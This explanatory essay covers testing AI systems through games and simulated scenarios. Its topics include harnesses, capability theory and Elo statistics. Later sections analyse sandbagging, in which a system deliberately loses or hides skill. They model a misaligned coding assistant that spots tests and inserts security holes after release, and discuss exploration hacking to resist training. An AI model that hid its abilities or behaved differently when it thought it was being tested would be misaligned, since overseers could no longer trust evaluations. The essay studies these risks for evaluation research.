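# Testing What AI Systems Can Do Through Games and Simulated Scenarios

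## What it means to test an AI system by its results

An outcome-based test scores an AI system by what it achieved, such as winning a game, making a profit, or completing a task. How the system reasoned and how it was built do not count toward the score. Researchers have tested programs with board games since the earliest days of AI, and have more recently added simulated situations, such as running a shop or attacking a practice computer network. Companies and journalists cite the results as evidence of what AI can and cannot do.

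A claim that a program plays chess at master strength rests on its record of games against opponents of known strength, and anyone can check that record without knowing how the program chooses its moves. In the early 1980s, people made this claim about Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories. The US Chess Federation gives each player an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength calculated from results. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory retrospective on the rival program Cray Blitz puts Belle's rating at 2250 and describes Belle as the first machine to reach master level. In a forum thread, *Question about Program called Belle*, a Cray Blitz author explained that the master's certificate required a rating of 2200 or more over at least 24 games. The reader who started the thread found it hard to believe that a program had played so well so early, and asked where to find Belle's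 games and whether its human opponents had been masters.

### Playing, asking and inspecting

A tester could also ask the system questions about chess. *ChessQA* (2025) does this with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A system that answers well may still play badly, as an informal match in June 2025 showed. Robert Caruso, an engineer, set ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, against Video Chess, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600 console. ChatGPT lost on the easiest setting, as Time Extension (2025) reported. Before the match, it had told Caruso that it was a strong player and would easily beat a program that looks only one or two moves ahead, as Hong reports in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*. During play, it gave solid advice and explained tactics but forgot captured pieces and confused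 rooks with bishops, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine*. It might well have earned a good mark on a written exam about tactics. This was one match with a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

Another way to judge an AI system is to examine how it works. A programmer who reads the code of an old chess program can find out how many moves ahead it searches and guess its strength from that. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer whom Hong interviewed, applied similar reasoning to the Atari match. He argued that chess is a search problem and that the Atari program searches, while a language model predicts the next word. Yet he also thought ChatGPT could probably win if it were allowed to write code and given a notepad to keep track of the game. The same design was therefore consistent with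 either a loss or a win, depending on the conditions. Knowing the design also didn't settle how much later language models would improve. By February 2026, two of Google's Gemini 3 models led a chess leaderboard for AI models and played markedly better than the previous generation, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

Inspecting a model's internals can still be useful. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a test can define success by a model's internal states as well as by its output. For chess, a researcher might look for an accurate internal record of where the pieces stand. That could explain why a model loses track of the board, which the result of a game alone cannot do. But the claim that a model plays at master strength is about results, and games are the direct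 way to check it.

### Games and scenario tests

When an AI system can talk, testers need to distinguish its messages from its results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of an attempt as the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking program may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

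Games make it easy to test a system by its results because fixed rules determine the legal moves, the end of play and the winner, so software can do the scoring and nobody has to judge the quality of play. In the chess contest announced in Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every language model plays each of the others in more than a hundred matches. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* describes games as usually a "closed world", in which a short tutorial can cover all the objects and moves, though not how to play well. Games still require skills that are useful elsewhere, such as planning a sequence of actions or reasoning about what an opponent will do. But the usual board games don't involve language or vision, and daily life has no strict turns or list of legal moves.

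Scenario tests are less tidy than games. They put the system in a simulated situation with many possible actions and a defined goal. The benchmark τ²-bench, for example, includes a simulated airline desk where one language model plays the customer and the model under test has to handle the request under the airline's policy. The tester has to define success and can get it wrong. Anthropic reports that on one flight-booking problem, its model Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, and the test scored this as a failure. Unclear instructions can also make a score wrong. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical computer tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without naming the file's location while the scoring software checked only one place, so a system could do the work and still fail. Both kinds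 of mistake are rare in chess, because its rules already define winning.

### Capability and performance

Performance is what a system did on a given occasion. Capability, following Harding and Sharadin, is what it would reliably succeed at under stated conditions if it tried. A tester can observe only performance and has to infer capability from it.

In 1983, just after Belle had reached its master rating, it played third board for Bell Laboratories against a Princeton team and lost to Mackenzie. Mackenzie left that tournament with a first rating of expert, the class below master. The loss does not refute the claim that Belle played at master strength, since a player with a master rating can still lose some games to weaker players.

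Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, raises a harder case about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Would such a machine be good at chess if it could beat a champion yet lose to an amateur? It surely would if it lost to amateurs only now and then. But if it lost to every amateur who played in a certain way, its rating would no longer predict its results, and Burden takes prediction to be the purpose of evaluation.

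A percentage score has the same weakness. Burden gives the example of a program that solves mazes. A score of 80% describes its performance on one set of mazes and depends on the difficulty of those mazes, which may have been trivial. The largest maze the program can reliably solve is closer to a measure of capability, because it doesn't change when the tester changes the mix of mazes.

A claim that a system performs a task "reliably" should also state how often it succeeds. Anthropic calculates that a system that completes a task in 75% of attempts will complete it three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). That may be good enough for a coding assistant whose user can try again, but probably not for a customer-service desk. A single failed item doesn't prove inability either, because the failure could come from chance variation in the model's output, an ambiguous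 question, or scoring software that misreads the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists these causes and therefore treats capability as a stable pattern over many similar items.

A system can also perform below its ability because the tester did not bring that ability out. Trying to bring it out, through better prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training, is called elicitation. The system may also sandbag, which means performing below its ability on a test, either on purpose or because it was trained to. A chess player who throws a game gets the same zero as one who could do no better, so a scorer who sees only the results cannot tell them apart.

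### The Mechanical Turk

A tester cannot assume that a system is a single thing, as a famous eighteenth-century exhibit shows. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a chess-playing automaton, later known as the Mechanical Turk, at the court of the Empress Maria Theresa in Vienna. A life-sized figure in Ottoman robes sat behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each showing, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to reveal clockwork, while a person inside moved out of view on a sliding seat. This hidden player used magnets under the board to follow the moves and levers to guide the figure's hand. The Turk won most of its games over 84 years of exhibitions, including games against Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin.

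Those wins were real, and anyone who bet on the Turk against its next visitor would usually have won. But the claim that its clockwork could play chess was false. The whole arrangement won the games, and its chess skill came from the person inside the cabinet. Several chess masters took that role over the decades, so the Turk's record reflects their varying strengths.

The Turk could perform the knight's tour from any starting square. In this puzzle, a knight must visit every square of the board once. The hidden operator did not need to work out the route, because the cabinet held a pegboard marked with the solution.

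In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was operating the Turk, but part of his argument, which relied on results, was wrong. He thought a true machine would play perfectly, and the Turk sometimes made mistakes. Belle's loss to Mackenzie shows that machines make mistakes too. It is seldom possible to tell from results alone what produced them. A thorough search of the cabinet would not always have been enough either. Mephisto, a London automaton of 1878, had nobody inside because a chess master in another room controlled it through mechanical and electrical links. A more informative test is to remove a part and play again. If Kempelen's critics had been able to run the clockwork with the operator out of the building, one game would have shown whether the machine could play by itself.

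### A model and its harness

Language models raise the same problem without any fraud. A model takes in text or images and produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the position, passes on its moves, and may add memory, tools or checks. Every result therefore comes from the model and the harness together.

The harness can make a large difference to a model's results. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess testbed for language models, includes a small model trained specially for chess. When the harness listed the legal moves, this model ranked 5th and attempted an illegal move 0.2% of the time. Without the list, it ranked 28th and attempted an illegal move 30.7% of the time.

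ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize, supplies a better-documented case. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old material, the score rose to 38.3%. This was elicitation in the strict sense, since the model itself had not changed.

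OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize has since measured an even larger effect with a later OpenAI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra reached 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort on the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. At the same effort, it reached 98.6% on a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Its best score on the second harness was 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% there, well above any of its Standard scores.

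ARC Prize publishes both figures because they have different uses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so its scores can be used to compare them. The second harness gives a model the memory features its maker designed for it, so its scores are closer to what the model can do in use. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading, as happened when Astra's 99.9% from the second harness circulated widely next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the mistake and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

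There is no agreed boundary between a model and its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly as the mathematical function at the core, and count everything else, even the software that splits text into pieces for it, as part of the test conditions. Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates an "agent", a model that acts over many steps, evaluates the model and its harness together. Either convention works if testers specify what their claim is about. This can be difficult with commercial products, because the company may have added filters, hidden instructions or a search tool that the tester never sees.

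Tools make the line even harder to draw. A language model that passes each position to a ready-made chess engine and copies out the reply contributes little more to the play than the Turk's clockwork did. In a further trial by ARC Prize, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and adds that the human testers had no such tools. That is a fair point about the comparison with people, but Astra made these tools itself, which the Turk's clockwork could not have done.

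A claim that a particular program plays chess at master strength raises three questions about the evidence. The first is whether the results show only that the program won these games, or also that it would do as well against the next opponent. The second is how confident we can be in that conclusion, since a chess federation accepts 24 games as enough but a lucky run can make any player look stronger than they are. The third is what the games missed, which could be a weakness that no opponent looked for or a strength that the program never showed.

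## What a win proves and what a loss leaves open

A tester needs an account of what "can" means before turning a list of wins and losses into a claim about what a program can do. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that this holds for AI evaluation in general. Researchers often present scores as direct measurements, but treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Harding and Sharadin offer such a theory for language models.

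### Success if the system tried

Harding and Sharadin define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried", a conditional analysis they adapted from a long philosophical debate about human abilities. They reject the simpler view that a model is capable of a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds, because success can be a coincidence. Someone who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries may only be separating vases in good condition from worn ones, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, a model told to answer 57 to everything will give the right sum for 23 + 34 without adding anything.

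The word "tried" seems to require a mind, so Harding and Sharadin define it in terms of explanation. In their sense, a model tries to do a task when aiming at that task best explains its output. They propose testing whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A model that is adding gives a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". The model instructed to always answer 57 fails because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24.

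In chess, a tester could shift one piece so that the best move changes, and separately describe the original position in another notation. A model that only recites memorised openings would probably continue the old line in the altered position.

A full evaluation on this theory uses many test items under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts. The tester discards every output that was not an attempt and measures how often the rest succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin caution that if the model tries on only a narrow range of items, the evidence for a broader ability is weak.

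The theory also helps explain the effects of training and prompting. Companies train chatbots on human ratings to make them refuse harmful requests. This mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves it able to succeed when it does, so a cleverly worded prompt can bring the behaviour back. Asking a model to write out its reasoning, by contrast, raises its chance of success once it is trying. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that testers who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate what a model can achieve.

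The theory is less helpful for catching a player who loses on purpose. A thrown game doesn't count against the player's ability, because it isn't an attempt to win. But the behavioural test can't distinguish a program that deliberately picks plausible second-rate moves from a mediocre program that is trying to win, since both respond to changes in the position and ignore changes in notation. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone never settles which explanation is best, and they suggest testers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

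### The trapped miners

In *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to accounts under which you can do something if and only if you would succeed if you tried. He imagines ten miners trapped by rising water in either shaft A or shaft B. You don't know which, and you can block only one shaft. If you tried to save all ten, you would have to guess, and you would pick A because you like the letter. The miners happen to be in A. Bob is in the same situation but prefers the letter B. You would succeed if you tried and Bob would fail, so conditional accounts imply that you can save the miners and Bob can't.

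Schwarz thinks this isn't true in any useful sense of "can". In the "effective" sense, you and Bob can both save the miners, because each of you can block shaft A, which would in fact save them. In the "transparent" sense, neither of you can, because neither of you can do anything that you know would save them. The conditional analysis matches neither sense.

A reader replied with a case in which the analysis gives a natural answer. Two people have a limited time to solve a maze. Each uses a generally good rule of thumb, but only one of the rules works in this maze. It seems natural to say that the person whose rule works can solve the maze and the other can't. Schwarz shared the intuition and suggested that we may be treating each person's rule as a fixed fact about them. He then raised a case that is harder for his own view, a maze with two exits, and did not resolve it.

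The objection is only a limited problem for testing machines if the tester varies the items. If the tester puts the miners in a random shaft each time, you and Bob will each save them about half the time, so neither of you would count as reliable. Schwarz thinks his objection extends to accounts that require a high rate of success across possible situations. It certainly applies to a badly designed test. If every item had the miners in shaft A, you would get full marks and Bob would get none, although neither of you knows anything about mines. Schwarz's effective sense is also too broad for a chess tester. A program that chooses legal moves at random can "effectively" beat a grandmaster, since some sequence of legal moves would do it. The tester wants to know whether the program can find such moves repeatedly.

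### One win and ten losses

Suppose a tester thinks a chess program is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong program that tries to win beats the chosen opponent in 95% of games, and a weak program does so in 1%. There is also a 10% chance that a strong program will deliberately lose every game to hide its skill. How much should one win, or a run of losses, change the tester's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, compares how likely the result is under each possibility. An able program wins the first game with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and a weak one with probability 0.01. The tester started at 50%, so the probability that the program is able after one win is 0.855 ÷ (0.855 + 0.01), or about 99%.

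Now suppose the program loses ten games in a row. An able program that was trying would do this with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. An able program that was hiding its ability would do it every time, so the probability of ten losses from an able program is almost exactly 0.1. For a weak program, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The probability that the program is able is therefore 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.904), or about 10%.

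The first loss alone lowered the probability that the program is strong to about 13%, so the other nine games added little. Further losses would eventually raise it, to about 21% after a hundred straight losses, because a weak program would probably have won at least one of those games by luck. A more careful program that was hiding its strength would win one game in a hundred. Its results would look the same as a weak program's, and the probability would stay at about 9% however many games they played.

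The value of the losses thus depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of hiding, while the value of the win hardly depends on it:

| Chance that an able program hides | Probability of ability after one win | Probability of ability after ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | below one in a trillion |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 36% |

A win is not conclusive, because a weak program still has a 1% chance of winning. If weak programs beat the opponent in 20% of games, the probability of ability would rise to only 81% after one win. A concealed helper, like the one in the Mechanical Turk, would similarly weaken the evidence. But a tester can measure how often weak programs win by having some of them play the same opponent under the same conditions. Playing more games does not provide a comparable way to measure the chance that a program is hiding its ability.

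When testers look for dangerous abilities in an AI system, a completed task shows that the system has at least the ability the task requires, but a failed task doesn't prove that it lacks that ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that security measures must guard against every ability a system has demonstrated and should go further, though nobody can be certain how much further.

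### Referees and opponents

Confirming a win doesn't require a strong player. To confirm checkmate, a referee looks at each square the king could move to and determines whether any piece can capture the attacker or block the attack. A beginner can do this in a minute, even if the winning combination took a master an hour to find. In many tasks, recognising a solution takes less skill than producing one.

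The opponent's strength matters far more than the referee's. Suppose an amateur loses 100 straight games to a chess master, then 100 more to an engine that would easily beat the master. The identical records show that both opponents are much stronger than the amateur, but not how much stronger the engine is than the master. For the same reason, rating formulas cannot give a definite rating to a player who has won every game.

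In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a related result about evaluators in general. The paper describes each agent by which inputs it can tell apart. An examinee that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can ignore the extra detail and behave like the evaluator's equal. An examinee that draws coarser distinctions must answer some pair of inputs the same way even though the evaluator can tell them apart, and the evaluator will notice if it tests that pair. A thorough test can therefore expose an examinee that falls short of the evaluator, but it cannot show how far an examinee surpasses the evaluator. Mahran also points out that a pass from an evaluator whose distinctions are too coarse for the job looks the same as a pass from an adequate one.

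Mahran's theorems concern the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary for skill but doesn't guarantee it. A system that only copies its input draws every distinction and may be able to do nothing else. Still, the practical advice fits games well. When a player wins every game, the tester learns more from a stronger opponent than from another hundred games against the same one. A varied group of opponents can also help, because one may reveal what another misses. Neither measure would catch a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, since Mahran proves that no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell the two apart.

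### A weak questioner and an all-powerful prover

A weak tester can sometimes learn more by asking questions than by playing. Computer scientists study this in the theory of interactive proofs. A questioner with limited computing time and a supply of random numbers puts questions to a prover with unlimited computing power, and doesn't trust the answers. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a prover can establish in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. (In both cases "limited" and "modest" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

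For many board games, working out who wins under perfect play on a board of any size is a problem in PSPACE, as long as the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial in the size of the board. So a prover can convince the questioner that White has a forced win, even though the questioner couldn't work this out alone.

The method turns the claim into arithmetic. A position counts as 1 if White wins from it and 0 otherwise. "White wins whatever Black replies" becomes a product, because a product of ones and zeros is 1 only if every factor is 1. "White has at least one winning move", for two possible moves with values a and b, becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Repeating this for every turn gives one enormous expression whose variables stand for the moves. The questioner cannot compute its value directly, but can exploit the fact that the expression is also defined when the variables take values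 other than 0 and 1, which correspond to no real move.

In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial that is supposed to show how the value depends on a single variable. The questioner checks that the polynomial agrees with the prover's previous claim, picks a random number, and substitutes it for the variable. The polynomial's value at that number becomes the next claim to check. After the last round, every variable has a number, so the questioner can compute what remains without the prover's help.

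A prover who starts from a false claim has to send a false polynomial to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at three points at most. If the questioner picks at random from a million numbers, the false polynomial has at most a three-in-a-million chance of matching the true one in that round. Shamir's proof includes extra steps to keep the degree low, so that the total chance of the questioner being fooled stays small.

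An ordinary chess match provides almost none of the assurance that an interactive proof does. A strong program playing White will beat a poor player whether or not White had a forced win, so the result doesn't test any claim about perfect play. In an interactive proof, the prover must answer questions about imaginary in-between moves, which requires having solved the whole game, and no chess engine can do that. The proof protects only against false claims, which almost never get through. If the prover deliberately answers badly, the questioner learns nothing about what it could have proved.

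### Ability relative to an evaluator

*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) uses another idea from the same field. A sequence of coin tosses is random enough for two people deciding who goes first in a game, but not if one of them has sensors that measure each toss and a computer that predicts how the coin will land. Computer scientists therefore call a source "pseudorandom" only with respect to a class of observers who cannot tell it from true randomness. The paper proposes that claims of machine intelligence should also be made with respect to a class of observers.

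Murty and colleagues define a capability as an ideal source of acceptable answers to a set of questions. An evaluator asks a system a series of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects the system. The evaluator can distinguish the system from the ideal source if its acceptance rates for the two differ by more than a chosen margin. Murty and colleagues apply this test to the process that produces a system. That process trains a model on sample answers for a capability, while a second process trains an evaluator on separate samples. The first process is pseudointelligent, relative to that kind of evaluator and a given set of capabilities, if with high probability the evaluator cannot distinguish the resulting model from the ideal source.

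Murty and colleagues conclude that a developer who spends more on a model should also spend more on evaluating it, and that an evaluator derived directly from a model cannot support a claim that the model is intelligent, because it would share the model's blind spots. The paper proves no bounds on how strong an evaluator has to be, so its main use is to make people state who did the testing. The claim that a system "plays at master strength" becomes "holds its own against this class of opponents", because another opponent might find a weakness that all of these missed.

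Murty and colleagues say that they are defining perceived intelligence, so their definition doesn't imply that ability itself depends on the evaluator. Whether a program would beat a particular grandmaster is a fact about the two players even if they never meet, though any evidence about it depends on who did the testing.

### A thousand clean tests

The 10% chance of hiding in the chess example was an assumption. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out what a system would do if it chose its behaviour to get through the tests. In its example, a company has built a coding assistant and fears that it may deliberately write code with security holes. The assistant is either aligned, meaning it aims to write secure code, or misaligned, meaning it prefers to insert holes once it is in use. The company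 considers the two equally likely. It runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if no test reveals a hole, and expects users to give it 10,000 tasks.

In the simplest case, a misaligned assistant inserts a hole in 1% of tasks, whether or not they are tests. The chance that it gets through 1,000 tests without inserting one is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. An assistant that passes therefore has odds of less than 1 in 20,000 of being misaligned.

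That figure no longer holds if the assistant can recognise every test. A misaligned assistant would then write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insert security holes after release. Since both kinds of assistant are certain to pass, the result gives the company no reason to change its initial estimate of 50%.

Kovařík and colleagues then suppose that the company's tests are perfectly realistic. The assistant cannot tell them from real use, so it has to choose a single rate, p, of inserting holes in both. In the simplest version, it gains one point for each hole it inserts after release and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is its chance of passing the tests, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, times the 10,000p holes it would then insert. This is highest when p is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, the assistant has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it would insert about ten holes in the 10,000 tasks after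 release.

The company's confidence should therefore be much lower than in the fixed case. An aligned assistant always passes and a misaligned one passes 37% of the time, so a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%. In this model, running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would not change that 27%, because the misaligned assistant would insert holes proportionally less often and still pass about 37% of the time. It would, however, insert only about one hole after release.

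The result is sensitive to the assistant's goals. If the assistant also gains from writing secure code for users, even slightly more than a thousandth of what it gains from inserting a security hole, the paper's formula implies that it does best never to insert one, because it would lose too much if caught.

Most real systems would fall between recognising every test and recognising none. Kovařík and colleagues model this by letting the assistant occasionally see a clear sign that it is in a test or in real use. Its best strategy depends on where the signs appear. If tests often contain a sign and real tasks rarely do, the absence of a sign suggests real use, so the assistant risks inserting holes and the tests can catch it. If real tasks contain signs and tests don't, the assistant can behave well until it sees one. With 1,000 tests, waiting is the better strategy if slightly more than one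 real task in a thousand contains a sign. If one in a hundred did, the assistant would pass every test and then insert about 100 holes in 10,000 tasks, and more tests would not help the company.

All these cases assume that the company recognises a hole when it sees one. In a final case, the assistant can also do harm that the tests cannot detect, so a misaligned assistant never has a reason to comply fully. Kovařík and colleagues stress that their models are simplified illustrations, and warn against applying the results to real systems whose circumstances don't match the assumptions.

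The coding example concerns intent, meaning what the assistant will do given that it can, but parts of the analysis also apply to ability. In both a clean record on the coding tests and a run of losses at chess, the tester looked for a certain behaviour and didn't see it. If the system can recognise tests, neither record rules that behaviour out. Positive results are still evidence of ability in that case. Kovařík and colleagues note that an assistant that recognises every test still shows a minimum level of ability by passing, because it cannot write secure code without being able to.

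Realism also helps in both cases, though less when testing for ability. A chess program whose goal is to lose test games and win real tournaments, but which cannot tell them apart, must either win some tests or lose some tournaments. The misaligned coding assistant faces a similar choice, since it gains nothing unless it eventually inserts a hole. But a program that has no use for its skill in the near future can hide it everywhere without losing anything, so realistic tests would give it no reason to reveal the skill.

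### Training a system to win

A tester who can recognise a win can also use it as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the successful behaviour more common. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, bases his "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis on this process. He suggests that if a model can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, they can almost always get the model to do it with existing training methods, even if it tries to hide the ability. The hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman models.

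Carlsmith gives the example of a computer that its owner doesn't know how to hack. Only someone who has hacked it can make a blue banana appear on the screen. A model knows how to hack it but would hate to do so. Carlsmith thinks the owner could train the model to produce the banana, mainly because the model already has the knowledge and each success gives training something to reinforce. A human spy can cooperate on a weapons project while staying loyal to another country, but nobody directly adjusts the spy's brain after each piece of work, as training does to a model.

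The main objection is that training can reinforce only what the model does. If the model never seriously tries to hack the computer, the banana never appears and there is nothing to reward. One critic compared this to a person who avoids nicotine addiction by never smoking. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times and the rewards are compared. If every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) use the term for when a model deliberately changes which actions it tries during training to influence the outcome. The models they built to underperform did resist reinforcement learning, but training on example solutions quickly recovered the ability.

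In chess, how well training can uncover a hidden skill depends on how thoroughly the program hides it. If the program imitates a weak player by winning one game in a hundred, training could reward those wins and build on them. A program that won only one game in a million would give the trainer almost nothing to reward. Easier opponents might help, since a program that always loses to a beginner no longer looks merely weak.

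Training on examples avoids the problem, because the model doesn't have to find the winning moves itself. This would be simple for chess, since strong engines can supply as many good games as needed. Carlsmith therefore considers a narrower hypothesis safer, one limited to tasks people can already perform. He also suggests that a model may not know which tasks those are. If it fails at one of them, people may train it on demonstrations and change its motives, so it might decide that hiding its ability is too risky. He points out that the hiding would then be prevented by the model's uncertainty rather than by the power of the training method.

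Training on examples may teach a skill instead of revealing one. A program that plays well after studying a million engine games may have been weak before. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if very little training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. In the debate over Carlsmith's hypothesis, one proposal was to count a model as capable of a task if about 1,000 demonstrations would be enough to get it to do the task. Without some such limit, "capable" would mean "able to do it after training", and the hypothesis would be true by definition.

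Carlsmith was unsure whether his hypothesis is true. It is most plausible for tasks like ordinary chess, where people can supply good examples and check the results. It is least plausible where nobody knows how to succeed, because there are no examples to train on and a program that always hides its ability never earns a first reward. A tester who has tried training and failed should therefore ask which situation applies. Suppose the program in the worked example still lost after training on a modest number of good games. The tester might reasonably lower the chance of hiding from 10% to 1%, and ten losses would then leave only a 1% chance that the program is able. If the training only rewarded wins and the program never won, the figure should stay much closer to 10%.

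## How many games it takes to support a claim

The worked example with ten losses used an assumed win rate for a strong program against a given opponent. In practice, a tester has to estimate that rate from games, and an estimate from a few games can be far off. The Elo formula converts a score into an estimate of strength and also gives the size of the likely error.

### From a score to a rating gap

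If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. A tester runs the formula backwards. If a program scores a fraction p of the points, its estimated lead is 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). This is only a gap between two players, so a claim about master strength also needs an anchor opponent, meaning one of known, fixed strength.

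To find the error, treat every game as a win or a loss that doesn't depend on the other games. Over n games, the observed score has a standard error, or typical distance from the true winning chance, of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope of the Elo curve converts this into rating points. The slope is the rise in expected score per point, and differentiating the formula gives (ln 10/400) × p(1 − p), or 0.00576 × p(1 − p). The result is

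standard error of the gap = 1 / (0.00576 × √(n·p(1 − p)))

For 100 games between equals, the standard error is about 35 rating points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the margin is about ±68 points. A program that scores 50 out of 100 against a master might therefore be anywhere from 68 rating points weaker than the master to 68 points stronger. A 68-point advantage is enough to score 60% in the long run.

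The minimum of 24 games required for Belle's master's certificate gives a margin of error of about ±139 points, even if the opponents are evenly matched with Belle and their ratings are exactly right. Belle's rating was only 50 points above the master threshold, so 24 games could not have shown that it played at master level.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. A margin of ±10 points takes about 4,600 games between equally strong players. Draws narrow the margin because they make scores vary less. If half the games are draws, the margin after 100 games falls from 68 points to 48. Two programs that make no random choices and always start from the same position may play the same game 100 times, which gives the tester only one game's worth of evidence.

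### The value of an even match

Now suppose the program wins 99 games out of 100. Its estimated lead is about 800 points, with a margin of error of about ±340. That margin is only a rough approximation because it depends on a single lost game. An exact calculation gives a 95% range of about 500 to 1,440 points. One more loss would cut the estimate by 122 points, compared with about 7 in an even match.

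| Rating gap | Expected score | 95% margin after 100 games | Games needed for a margin of ±68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ±68 | 100 |
| 200 | 76% | ±80 | about 140 |
| 400 | 91% | ±118 | about 300 |
| 800 | 99% | ±340 | about 2,500 |

An opponent near the system's strength therefore gives the tester the most information, though the match doesn't have to be exact. An opponent 200 points away requires only about 40 extra games per hundred. A tester who doesn't know the system's strength can start with a few games against each of several anchor opponents, then play most of the remaining games against the one that scores closest to half.

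### What famous scores support

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. If the two had been equally strong, the five games could have gone 32 equally likely ways. AlphaGo wins all five games in one of these and exactly four in another five, so its chance of doing at least as well as 4–1 would have been 6 in 32, or 19%. Even a player 110 Elo points weaker than the opponent would win at least four of five games about 5% of the time.

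Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws. If two equal players have three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two, so this score is hardly evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. It is much better evidence that Deep Blue was close to Kasparov's level. A player rated 400 Elo points lower than their opponent wins about one decisive game in eleven, and would win two or more out of three only about 2% of the time.

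Master, an online version of AlphaGo, won 60 games in a row against strong Go players around the start of 2017. Between equal players, a run like that would happen about once in a billion billion attempts. A tester can put a lower limit on the gap in strength by finding the chance of winning each game that would make 60 straight wins a one-in-twenty event. That chance is the 60th root of 0.05, or 95.1%, which corresponds to a gap of about 515 rating points. The run therefore supports the claim that Master was at least about that much stronger than its typical opponent in fast online games.

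### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess engine, need far more precision than this because many of the changes they propose would add only a point or two to its rating. If no games were drawn, a margin of ±1 point would take more than 460,000 games. When a change is clearly good or clearly bad, most of those games would be wasted, because far fewer would be enough to show it.

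Watching the score and stopping when the lead looks large enough produces false positives. In a simulation posted in the forum thread *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?*, a tester planned a match of 12,000 games, checked the result after every 1,000, and stopped if the lead exceeded two standard errors. A useless change passed 9.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a single check at the end, because each extra check was another opportunity for the lead to exceed the threshold by chance.

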